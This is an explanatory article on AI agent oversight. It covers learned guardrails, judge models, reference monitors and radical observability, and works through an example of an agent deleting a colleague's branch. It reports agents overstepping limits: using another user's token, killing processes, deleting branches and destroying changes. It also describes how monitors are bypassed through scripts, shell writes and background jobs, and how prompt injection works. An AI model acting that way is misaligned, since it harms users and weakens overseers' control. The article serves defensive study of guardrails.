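# Learned guardrails and radical observability for AI agents in deployment

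## Agents, guardrails and records: the terms and an example

Learned guardrails and radical observability are two approaches to overseeing AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and contacting other systems. A learned guardrail is a trained model, or a set of rules derived from data, that checks an agent's actions before they take effect in order to stop harmful ones. Radical observability is the demand for a complete record of what an agent did, one that the agent cannot alter and that somebody reads, so that people can find out about harmful actions. Both approaches matter more as companies give agents wider access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine.

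### A coding agent and an old branch

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes agents as systems that direct their own processes and choose their own tools, with little human input. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the time of GPT-4. They consider a system more agentic when it can handle more complex goals and surroundings, adapts better to the unexpected and needs less supervision.

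Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a one-line instruction to tidy up the old branches in a repository. A repository holds a project's files together with their history, and a branch is a separate line of work within it. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while others, called remote branches, are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent requests a list of all branches with the date and author of the last change to each, picks out those unchanged for ninety days, and proposes a command to delete one of them, a remote branch named payments-retry. A colleague's nightly tests still run from that branch, although she has had no reason to change it for months.

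Each such request, whether to list the branches or delete one, is a tool call. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the model receives the current state, plans, acts through a tool and observes the outcome; harnesses in production also limit the number of steps, the cost and the running time.

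The word "harness" is recent, and its scope varies. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of its work. It distinguishes the harness from the environment, the world in which the task takes place, which here includes the shared server and the colleague's tests. For oversight, it is enough to use "harness" in a narrower sense, for the software that passes tool calls from the model to the tools and returns the results, because that is where somebody can still refuse the proposed deletion of payments-retry.

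The trajectory is everything in the task, in order: the programmer's one-line instruction, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) that ninety days without a change makes a branch old, the listing command and its output, and the delete command and the server's confirmation. The listing may name the colleague as the author of the last change, but nothing in the trajectory shows that she still needs the branch.

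### Cases from Anthropic's incident log

The example closely follows a real incident. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about the company's coding agent, draws on an internal log of agent misbehaviour. The log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. In the post's account, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a delete command. In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent attempted migrations, which change how a database stores its data, on a production database, which live services depend on. Anthropic attributes all three cases to overeagerness rather than malice, because the agent was working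 on the user's problem but went further than the user intended.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic issued with the model in early 2026, describes similar cases. When the model was asked to open a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) but was not logged in, it searched an internal system, found a token, identified it as another user's, and used it. In other cases it shut down all of a user's processes to stop one that seemed broken, and destroyed a user's existing changes in a git repository. It also set an environment variable whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for other than its intended purpose would lose their job. Anthropic saw no sign of systematic deception among hundreds of observations from internal use.

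This is a developer's account of its own models, and the engineering post gives no count of incidents, so the log shows what kinds of things go wrong but not how often. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness; an honest mistake about how far the effects reach; prompt injection, where instructions planted in a file or web page redirect the agent; and misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. The branch example lies somewhere between the first two. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see the fourth in practice. *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on observing agents from outside, notes that OpenAI has since begun to disclose cases in which its agents took misaligned actions, starting in September 2026.

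### Training, limiting, checking and recording

Four kinds of safeguard could bear on the fate of payments-retry, and discussions of agent safety often run them together.

Training changes what the agent tends to propose. A model that its developer has trained to be careful with irreversible commands would probably show the programmer a list and ask which branches to delete, but training doesn't guarantee this. In over a hundred realistic coding scenarios, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 more consistently cautious than its predecessor about risky git operations. But in tests on graphical interfaces, where the testers had made the task impossible, the same model used unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them.

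Limiting permissions restricts what the agent can do, whatever it proposes. If its credentials let it read from the shared server but not delete there, the command fails and the branch survives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports the company's case for setting fixed limits of this sort on files, network and execution, rather than relying only on permission prompts or safeguards in the model. Such limits cap the damage a failure can do, rather than making failure less likely. But a ban on deletion protects a dozen dead branches as well as payments-retry, so the agent cannot finish the job.

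Checking lets the agent keep its access but examines each use of it. The harness holds the delete command until a guardrail, which is a check outside the agent, allows it, blocks it, sends it back with a reason or escalates it to a person. In this example, the guardrail might block the command because "old branches" does not clearly include branches on the shared server. The agent could then clean up the local branches and ask about the rest. A person can also do the checking. Claude Code by default asks its user to approve commands and file changes, but users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic built auto mode, which has a model handle the approvals, because people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention.

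Recording doesn't prevent the deletion, so the branch still disappears and the colleague's tests fail that night. But the next morning the team can see which command removed the branch, when, and on what instruction. If the listing also included the identifier of the branch's last saved state, they can usually restore the branch.

Different parties control these safeguards. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the system more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate purchasing, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Since any of them might have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others. Anthropic divides what shapes an agent's behaviour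 into model, harness, tools and environment, and asks for safeguards that cover all four. Training changes the model, a guardrail usually runs in the harness, and permissions govern the tools and the environment.

### Rules, trained models and two kinds of error

A guardrail checks an agent's behavior against a policy, a written statement of what the agent may, must and must not do. A rule-based guardrail expresses the policy as handwritten conditions, for instance that no agent may delete a remote branch without explicit approval. Such a rule always enforces its condition in the cases it covers. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested domain-specific agents and found that, without guardrails, between 20% and 78% of task runs broke requirements that rules could enforce. The rules made those violations impossible, and the agents' task success did not fall.

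*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that guardrails of this family need precise specifications that engineers must write by hand, and that this gets harder as agents take on more open-ended work. For example, a rule can identify a remote deletion, but whether "tidy up" authorised it depends on what the person meant.

A learned guardrail decides such questions with a trained model or with rules derived from data. Some developers train a model for this one job, while others use a prompted judge, which is a general language model with written instructions for assessing actions. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, is a prompted judge. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to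 the task, or unsafe. When it refuses an action, it gives a short explanation, which the agent uses to propose a different one. *AgentGuard* (2026) instead derives 15 guardrails from 461 recorded failures of coding agents.

In practice the two kinds mix. Auto mode uses a fixed rule to allow file reads and edits inside the project, and sends shell commands and some other actions to a prompted judge. The delete command for payments-retry would go to the judge.

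Any guardrail can err in two directions, and each error has its own rate:

- False-positive rate = acceptable actions that the guardrail blocks or flags ÷ all acceptable actions
- Miss rate = unacceptable actions that the guardrail lets through ÷ all unacceptable actions

The false-positive rate and the miss rate are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose that in one week an agent proposes 1,000 acceptable actions and 10 unacceptable ones, and the guardrail blocks 20 of the acceptable actions and 8 of the unacceptable ones. Its false-positive rate is 2% and its miss rate is 20%, yet 20 of its 28 blocks were mistaken. Neither rate means much alone, since a guardrail that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. For auto mode, Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on ordinary employee traffic and a miss rate of 17% on a small set of real overeager actions.

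Both rates also depend on the policy. If the team has agreed that anyone may delete a branch after ninety days, blocking the deletion of payments-retry counts as a false positive, even if the colleague would be glad the branch was kept.

### Observability, ordinary and radical

Software engineers used the term "observability" long before AI agents. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies tools for collecting data about how software runs, explains it as the ability to understand a system from outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. Control theory has a stricter, mathematical definition. The most important questions are those nobody foresaw, so by OpenTelemetry's standard, developers have instrumented a program properly when they can explain a new fault with the data they already collect.

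The data take a few standard forms. A log is a message with a timestamp, such as a line recording that payments-retry disappeared at 14:05, and it lacks context on its own. A span records one operation from start to finish, with its details, and a trace joins spans into the path of a whole request. For the branch task, the trace would place the listing and the deletion under the programmer's instruction, so a reader could see how they are connected. Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to agents, saying that the harness should log every model call, tool call and use of memory, and link each action to what led to it. In policy research, *Visibility into AI Agents* calls for broader information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

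"Radical observability" has no standard technical definition. It is most useful as a name for three demands that together go well beyond keeping good logs.

The first is completeness, which means the record should cover every action and its effects. A trajectory is incomplete. *AgentSpy* describes it as a log that the agent keeps about itself, and one that does not show what the programs the agent starts do. If the agent had run a clean-up script from the repository, the trajectory might contain the script's name and a success message but no list of deleted branches. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning they return, so the user can see the agent's actions but not its stated reasons for them.

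The second demand is integrity. *AgentSpy* observes that a log kept by the agent itself is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates, so something outside the agent has to do the recording, and the agent must be unable to change the result. Engineers can add a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes or deletions detectable. Even without bad intent, an agent told to free disk space could delete old log files as readily as old branches.

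The third requirement is that a person or program reads the record. During internal testing of Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a monitor based on an older model over a sample of about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code, then analysed what the monitor had flagged. Anthropic would have learned of a harmful deletion among the other 90% only if somebody noticed the damage and reported it.

### Prevention and record

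A guardrail checks an action at the only point when it can still be prevented, but it has little information to go on. Auto mode's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text and the results of its commands so that the agent's justifications and hostile text in files can't influence the verdict. This also removes the listing with the colleague's name. The judge would probably still block the deletion of payments-retry, because the request was vague and the deletion destructive, and Anthropic names the clean-up of old branches as a case for blocking. But it would do so without the information that the branch belongs to a colleague, which is what makes the deletion harmful. If the programmer had asked for the removal of every remote branch older than ninety days, the judge would have had little reason to block it, and the colleague would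 have lost her branch even though the guardrail was working as designed.

A record can keep growing after the event, so it can hold nearly all of this: the listing, the reasoning, the deletion, and later the failed tests and the colleague's complaint. It prevents nothing by itself, but people can use it to build or correct a guardrail, as *AgentGuard* did with its recorded failures. Anthropic also tuned its judge to overeagerness and honest mistakes because internal testing had supplied examples of both. Measuring a guardrail's miss rate requires records too, since nobody can count the unacceptable actions it let through unless something else captured them. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions has 52 cases, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it.

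## Where a guardrail checks an agent's actions

The agent's proposal to delete payments-retry is only text until the harness executes it, and a guardrail checks it before then. How much harm the guardrail can prevent depends on where in the task the check occurs, what information comes with each action, and whether the agent can act without passing the check.

### The interception loop

The harness holds a proposed call and gathers the context for the check: the policy, the programmer's instruction, the command and perhaps some earlier steps. Depending on the guardrail's verdict, the harness then runs the call, refuses it, sends it back to the agent with a reason or passes it to a person. The agent continues from the response it receives.

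*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the loop formally. Let s be the state of the agent's surroundings, t the proposed call, and Δ a function that gives the state after a call. While the call waits, the monitor computes s′ = Δ(s, t) and applies the policy to s′. If the policy rejects s′, the monitor blocks the call, keeps s as the current state and sends the agent structured feedback. Otherwise the tool runs, and the next check starts from s′. In the branch task, s′ is a server without payments-retry. The scheme requires a usable Δ, which is easy to define for a delete command and much harder for a call that starts an unfamiliar program.

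Agents can be much more likely to comply when a refusal includes the reason. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They replayed coding sessions in which an agent broke a project rule, and let the agent continue for up to five steps after the engine stepped in. The agent went on to comply in 97.7% of the detected violations when it received an explanation, such as that it had to run the tests before committing, and in 31.4% when it received a bare denial. An AI model judged these outcomes. Among the 76 sessions that broke no rule, it also counted 18 wrongful interventions with explanations and one with bare denials, perhaps because an agent acts on a mistaken explanation.

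To pass a call to a person, the harness must be able to wait. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only release or refuse a call has to decide at once with the evidence it has. Since it often cannot establish what the user intended, it will either refuse some legitimate work or release some attacks. A monitor that can hold an effect and release it later can enforce strictly more policies. For example, it could hold the deletion of the payments-retry branch overnight, until somebody had asked the colleague. Holding an effect requires a staging area for it. If the monitor later refuses the deletion, it must also tell the agent, or the agent will carry on as if the branch were gone.

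### Before, during and after the action

A check on the user's input runs before the agent acts, so it could prevent any harm the agent would cause. But it examines only the request, and an agent can cause harm while carrying out a harmless request such as "tidy up the old branches".

A guardrail that checks a proposed call has the exact command before it runs, so this is the best point at which to catch a direct deletion. However, the guardrail can check only what is in the call. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool called validate_patch, which checks a code change as advertised but also deletes a system file of group passwords. The deletion appears in neither the call nor its output.

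A guardrail that checks a tool result acts after the call has run, so it cannot prevent that call's effects. It can still protect the next step. For example, if an outsider has planted instructions in a web page, the guardrail can remove them before the agent reads the page. Checking the result can also reveal facts that matter for a later call, such as the colleague's name in the branch listing.

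A guardrail can check some policies only by reading the whole trajectory. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policy statements from the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that 16% depended on the order of several events or on the flow of data between them. For example, the commit alone doesn't show whether an agent followed the rule "Run the full test suite before committing." A guardrail that reads the trajectory before each call can block the next step but cannot undo earlier ones.

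A reviewer who checks an agent's work after it finishes can have all the evidence but can only repair the damage. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, gives this as the reason to intervene while the agent runs. Even a check moments after an action can come too late. AgentSentinel, one of the systems Joos and Pradel tested, reads operating-system events just after they occur and kills the process responsible if a model judges them unsafe. In 24 of 340 attacks, the full harm had already happened by the time it intervened, and in 37 more, part of the harm had.

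Joos and Pradel's own system, AgentBouncer, moves the check below the tool call, to the system calls that a running tool makes. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open or delete a file. AgentBouncer holds each one until a fixed list, an earlier decision or a language model has settled it. They combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing an attack, gave a coding agent ordinary bug-fixing tasks at the same time, and compared the placements:

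| What the system checks | System | Attacks that succeeded | Acceptable calls wrongly blocked, no attack | Tasks solved, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 99.4% | – | 71.5% |
| The opening prompt | Llama Guard 4 | 84.1% | – | 75.3% |
| Each proposed call, against handwritten rules | AgentSpec | 28.8% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Each proposed call, with a trained classifier | Llama Guard 4 | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.2% |
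| Each proposed call, against a plan | Drift | 83.5% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
| System events, just after they occur | AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| System calls, before they run | AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 3.4% | 72.9% |

When Llama Guard 4 checked each call, it stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. When AgentBouncer wrongly denies an action, it blocks a single system call rather than the whole tool call, and many programs can keep running after a denial. Only 0.25% of acceptable tool calls failed because of AgentBouncer.

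The inventors tested their own system with one agent. All 340 cases are attacks, from 17 categories, and none involves an agent misreading a vague instruction, so the table is better evidence about hidden effects than about overeagerness.

### How much the guardrail should read

The same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. Joos and Pradel give the example of adding a line to .bashrc, a file of commands that runs whenever a user opens a shell. An agent asked to change the shell's settings needs to do this, but an agent updating a project's documentation does not. Zheng and colleagues found that policies usually depend on context. Of the policies that a system could in principle check, only 26% spelled out everything needed to apply them. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the test suite", and 9% depended on the current request.

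Too little context leads to both missed attacks and false positives. The input to AgentBouncer's model shows that a program is trying to write to .bashrc but not the content, and 5 of the 20 attacks of that kind succeeded. AgentSentinel's model does not receive the address or content of web requests, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. Outdated context also causes errors. On ordinary tasks, 29 of AgentSentinel's 36 false positives came from judging an event against a tool call that was no longer current.

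A guardrail that reads an agent's whole trajectory can be influenced by it, since much of the text was written by outsiders or the agent. Designers differ in what they withhold. AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs, which may contain planted instructions, but includes the agent's stated reason for the call, because it explains why a puzzling action might be necessary. Auto mode's judge receives neither. Joos and Pradel acknowledge the risk in their choice. Attacks that placed text in the user's task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks, although most of these successes involved actions that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

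Every judgement also takes time. AgentBouncer's model takes 3.3 seconds per decision, and an ordinary bug fix produces about 28,000 system calls and network requests to judge. Sending them all to the model would take more than 25 hours and cost about $13. A fixed list of trusted resources handles nearly 97% of them, and reusing earlier decisions handles most of the rest, which leaves about eight for the model. Even with these shortcuts, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60.

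Remembering decisions also creates a risk, because a permission can remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed. In one run, the model allowed a harmless read of a system file and extended the permission to the whole directory. A malicious tool later read another file there without the model judging the new request. Two of the 36 successful attacks on AgentBouncer resulted from remembered permissions.

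### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied an older form of this problem, which was how to let people with different security clearances share one computer when some of them might write hostile programs. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

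Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that limit whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check did not always take place. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

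Security engineers call the second requirement complete mediation, meaning that every access to a protected object must pass through the authorisation that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) concludes that mediation is complete for an agent only if the agent cannot act without passing through the check. This depends on how engineers connect the guardrail to the agent, and a trained model has no advantage here over a handwritten rule. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole process, so an agent could still use the shell to make a file write that the file tool had refused. Developers can also misjudge how much their own guardrail covers. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway for tool calls,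 withdraws an earlier claim that the gateway mediated all of 123 paths. A later count found 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43.

An agent could tamper with a learned guardrail by changing its program or by influencing the text it reads. Engineers can protect the program in familiar ways. AgentBouncer runs in a separate container from the agent's tools, and ActPlane loads its main rules before the agent starts and gives the agent no way to change them. The text is less well protected. Li and colleagues found that a model acting as permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. Even an agent that isn't hostile might sway the verdict with a confident but mistaken explanation. Policies that exist only as instructions in the agent's own prompt are even less protected, and Li and colleagues judge that they meet none of Anderson's requirements.

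Learned guardrails fail the requirement of being small enough to verify. The version of Llama Guard in the comparison above has 12 billion parameters, and nobody can inspect them and establish that the model will return the right verdict on every command. Testing gives error rates on the cases tried, which is not the kind of assurance Anderson wanted.

A monitor that does something simpler can meet the requirement. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a compact program whose functions have mathematical proofs. The proofs cover how the program enforces the installed policy, but the monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from that policy. Like other rule-based guardrails, it also does not determine what the user meant.

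When Joos and Pradel removed the model from AgentBouncer and denied everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks solved fell from 73% to 8%. This favours using a small fixed mechanism to intercept every action and a learned model to decide the cases that rules cannot. Engineers can then hope to verify the interception to Anderson's standard, although the model's verdicts will still sometimes be wrong.

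### Measuring which actions pass the check

People can measure whether a deployed control is invoked every time. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a request to a remote tool server or a job handed to a scheduler. It also defines eight arrangements of controls. One has no control, and the others place checks in a gateway between the harness and its tool servers, in the harness, inside the agent's process or in the kernel.

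The method first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then runs 15 fixed actions through a working deployment, replaying them instead of having a model generate them so that every run is the same. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and guardscope compares this with the control's own record of its decisions. An action counts as checked if it crossed the control, bypassed if it took effect without crossing it, and prevented if something outside the policy stopped it, such as a block on network traffic. Before each run, the control has to reject a forbidden action, so that a control that hasn't started properly isn't mistaken for one with poor coverage.

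Toyoda and colleagues used two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw. The controls included the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source gateway called agentgateway, Pi's own permission system and policy engine, and ActPlane. A gateway alone checked only the tool calls sent over HTTP. Combining the Microsoft gateway with Pi's permission system checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or used credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight but missed one network message and all seven tool calls. By these counts, adding ActPlane to the Microsoft gateway and Pi's permission system would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but nobody ran all three together.

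Of the 15 paths analyzed, a gateway unconditionally checks between one and three, depending on what the deployment routes through it. Controls in the harness or the agent's process check five. A kernel-level control could check 13 if its developers covered every relevant kind of event, but it can't link the file paths and network addresses it detects to a particular tool call or task. Five paths bypass all controls above the kernel, even in combination. Most of the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified operate above the kernel.

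The 15 actions measured use only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 are derived from the designs. An action counts as "checked" if it went through the control, even if the verdict was wrong.

### A script that deletes the branch

One of the five paths is the background process, which could easily determine whether payments-retry is deleted. Suppose the repository contains a maintenance script, and the agent proposes to run it instead of writing its own delete command. The guardrail receives a call to run a project script whose name fits the instruction, and allows it. The script then deletes the old remote branches, and no tool call mentions payments-retry. If the script starts a background job, the call returns and the harness reports success while the deletions are still running, with no further check at the tool-call level.

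Zheng and colleagues tested cases much like this one. They had an agent generate 114 sessions that broke a project rule, a third through a direct tool call, a third through a script and a third through a file that looked harmless. A prompted judge, a set of pattern-matching rules and a system that tracks data between tool calls each detected 34% to 40% of the violations. Each detected almost none of the violations that used harmless-looking files. ActPlane detected 77% of all violations. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so the averages do not indicate how often indirect violations happen in ordinary work.

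A guardrail could read the script before allowing it to run, which would help with a short script but hardly at all with a compiled program. A check on system calls would run when the script contacted the server. But for connections other than web requests, AgentBouncer's model receives only the server's address and port, so it couldn't distinguish deleting a branch from saving work to one. ActPlane can recognise particular git commands inside a script, but someone would still have to write a rule specifying which branches to protect, and only the colleague knew that payments-retry was one of them.

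## Models trained to judge what an agent does

Once the harness has stopped the command to delete payments-retry, something has to decide whether the command may run. If no handwritten rule settles the question, the harness can pass it to a model. In its basic form, such a guard is a function G that takes the task x and the trajectory so far, τ:

G(x, τ) → a verdict, a score or advice

When the guard checks an action before it runs, τ ends with the proposed action. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which the guard receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier actions with their results, and the proposed action. The guard returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and reports whether the context contains a source of risk, the type of risk and, optionally, which step was unsafe. It reports the source of risk separately from the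 verdict because an agent can read a planted instruction and ignore it, in which case the context is risky but the action is safe.

A score lets a deployer treat doubtful cases differently from clear ones. With a score between 0 and 1, for example, a team could block everything above 0.9, allow everything below 0.1 and ask a person about the rest. Engineers can get a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word as it writes. The guard in *Trust No Tool* (2026) compares the probabilities of the continuations "low_risk" and "high_risk" after a description of the trajectory and the proposed action. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) takes its score from a model's internal states instead of a label that the model writes out.

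Advice is the explanation the agent receives with a refusal, for example that remote branches may belong to other people and the agent should ask first.

### From screening text to judging actions

Guards of this kind grew out of content moderation. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) to classify users' prompts and models' replies by type of harm. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that this approach is weak for agents because Llama Guard judges a command that erases a whole file system by the surrounding text, not by the fact that the action is irreversible.

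As language models began to use tools, researchers built guards that judged actions. GuardAgent (2024) generates code to check an agent's behaviour against a user's safety request. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes ShieldAgent (2025) as translating plain-language rules into probabilistic circuits, a formal structure for reasoning with uncertain rules, and checking the agent's trajectory against them.

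In 2026, several groups trained guards directly on agent trajectories. AgentDoG diagnoses whole trajectories, and StepGuard, from an overlapping team, also checks single actions before they run. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to robots, with a guard that receives a camera image and a proposed action, such as watering a plant that stands above a power strip.

### Prompted judges, classifiers and guards that read a policy

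A prompted judge needs no training data, and its owner can change its behaviour by editing its instructions. The judge's instructions in *OSGuard* list grounds for blocking an action, including irreversible loss the user did not clearly ask for, exposure of passwords or private files, and a sweeping action where a narrower one would be enough.

DeAction, the prompted judge that Ning, Jones and colleagues introduced in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), checks actions in stages. A quick check passes any action that is clearly a normal step in the task. For the rest, the model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's goal. It reads a short summary of each earlier step instead of a screenshot, which cuts the input from over 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per step to 41. In live tests,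 the quick check passed 45% of actions, and DeAction took up 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step.

A fine-tuned classifier learns its standard from labelled examples, so it can be much smaller. StepGuard, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 83.0% accuracy on complete trajectories in its developers' tests, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a prompt. On single actions, StepGuard averaged 84.8% and GPT-5.4 81.3%. But if a team changes its mind about what is acceptable, it may have to train the classifier again.

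A policy-reading guard takes the written policy as input along with the trajectory, so the team can change the rule on old branches without retraining the guard. Wen and colleagues give the example of buying alcohol, which a shopping site may allow but a company's procurement rules may forbid. Their guard, PolicyGuard-4B, takes the policy, the list of actions and the type of website, and outputs "violation" or "no_violation". Some violations it has to detect are cumulative, as when an agent fills a basket with permitted items whose total price exceeds the budget.

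In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared their trained guard with the cheaper option of putting the same policy in the agent's own prompt. The guard reduced the rate of successful attacks by 40–44% relative to the policy prompt alone and rejected fewer acceptable requests. They built the training environments, the test and the guard themselves, but the test used 254 scenarios that they kept out of training and that people reviewed.

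### Collecting and labelling trajectories

Training these models requires trajectories, and real harmful ones are scarce. Wen and colleagues took 733 ordinary trajectories of a web agent, reduced each to a uniform list of steps, and had GPT-4o draft two or three policies for each. People then filtered the drafts, leaving 2,195 policies. Matching these with trajectories gave more than 314,000 pairs, from which the team selected 59,997 to form PolicyGuardBench. In about 42% of the selected pairs, the trajectory violates the policy.

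Other researchers generate the harmful trajectories. StepGuard's data engine selects a source of risk, a type of failure and a kind of harm, then has a model plan a task in which a particular action will be the first unsafe one. A simulator generates the tools' responses. Shang and colleagues instead execute the tool calls in working environments and record the outcomes, which gives stronger evidence of whether a call broke the policy.

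Suppose a team turned the branch task into a training record. It might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | The agent may delete local branches unchanged for ninety days. It may delete a remote branch only if the user names the branch or confirms the deletion. |
| Instruction | Tidy up the old branches. |
| Step 1 and result | List all branches. The list includes payments-retry, a remote branch last changed by a colleague more than ninety days ago. |
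| Step 2, proposed | Delete payments-retry from the server. |
| Verdict | Unsafe |
| Unsafe step | 2 |
| Source of risk | The agent's own error |
| Explanation | The user neither named this remote branch nor confirmed its deletion. |

Step 1 is safe because it only reads. The explanation leaves out the colleague's nightly tests because they don't appear in the trajectory, and a label that relied on them would train the guard to guess. *OSGuard* likewise gives its annotators exactly the information the guard will have.

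A model trained on one unsafe record could learn the wrong lesson, for instance that deleting remote branches is always unsafe. StepGuard's engine therefore keeps the steps before the unsafe action and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent would decline to delete payments-retry, and in the other, it would delete the old local branches and ask about the remote ones. The engine also generates a separate harmless task with the same tools, such as deleting a remote branch the user has named. Adding these harmless tasks raised StepGuard's F1, a combined measure of misses and false positives, from 69.2 to 75.2 on one test of single actions. Choi and colleagues apply the same idea to physical hazards by including scenes where the power strip is under the plant but the robot moves the strip instead of watering.

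People rarely label all the records. For PolicyGuardBench, annotators labelled a sample to settle the guidelines, a language model labelled the rest in the same way, and people reviewed the cases where the model was unsure or inconsistent. For StepGuard, the plan supplies the label, a program checks the record's structure, and a language model judges whether the scenario is realistic and whether the marked step is the first unsafe one.

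### The loss, the balance and the score

During training, the guard assigns a probability to each label, and the classification loss penalises it for a low probability on the correct one. For a batch of n records with correct labels yᵢ:

L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7 for the branch record, that record adds 0.36 to the sum. At a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.61, so training changes the model's parameters more. For guards that write their answers, such as StepGuard, training applies the same loss to each token of a reference answer.

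This loss does not control how the errors divide between misses and false positives. After the first stage of training, StepGuard wrongly flagged 30.7% of safe examples and missed 8.9% of unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the guard writes several answers to each record and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer receives half a point for the correct verdict and another half if it also gives the correct type of risk. The team gave extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was currently judging less accurately. False positives fell to 21.6%, while misses rose to 13.6%. In AgentDojo, a simulated setting with planted instructions, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 85.3% with standard reinforcement learning to 90.7% with the weighting, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

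A team that sets thresholds on the score also needs the score to be calibrated. When a calibrated guard gives verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, train for calibration directly. They write each case in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's trajectory. For one version, let c be the guard's confidence in its verdict and r the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions of the same case. The penalty is:

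λ₁ · max(0, c − r − δ₁)² + λ₂ · max(0, r − c − δ₂)²

The δ terms are small tolerances. The team sets λ₁ above λ₂ to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a person can still review a case where the guard is unsure. If the guard is 95% confident about the branch trajectory but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% elsewhere, the penalty with a tolerance of 0.05 is 0.09 times λ₁. Without the penalty term, calibration error on one test of agent trajectories rose from 7.9 to 26.4 points.

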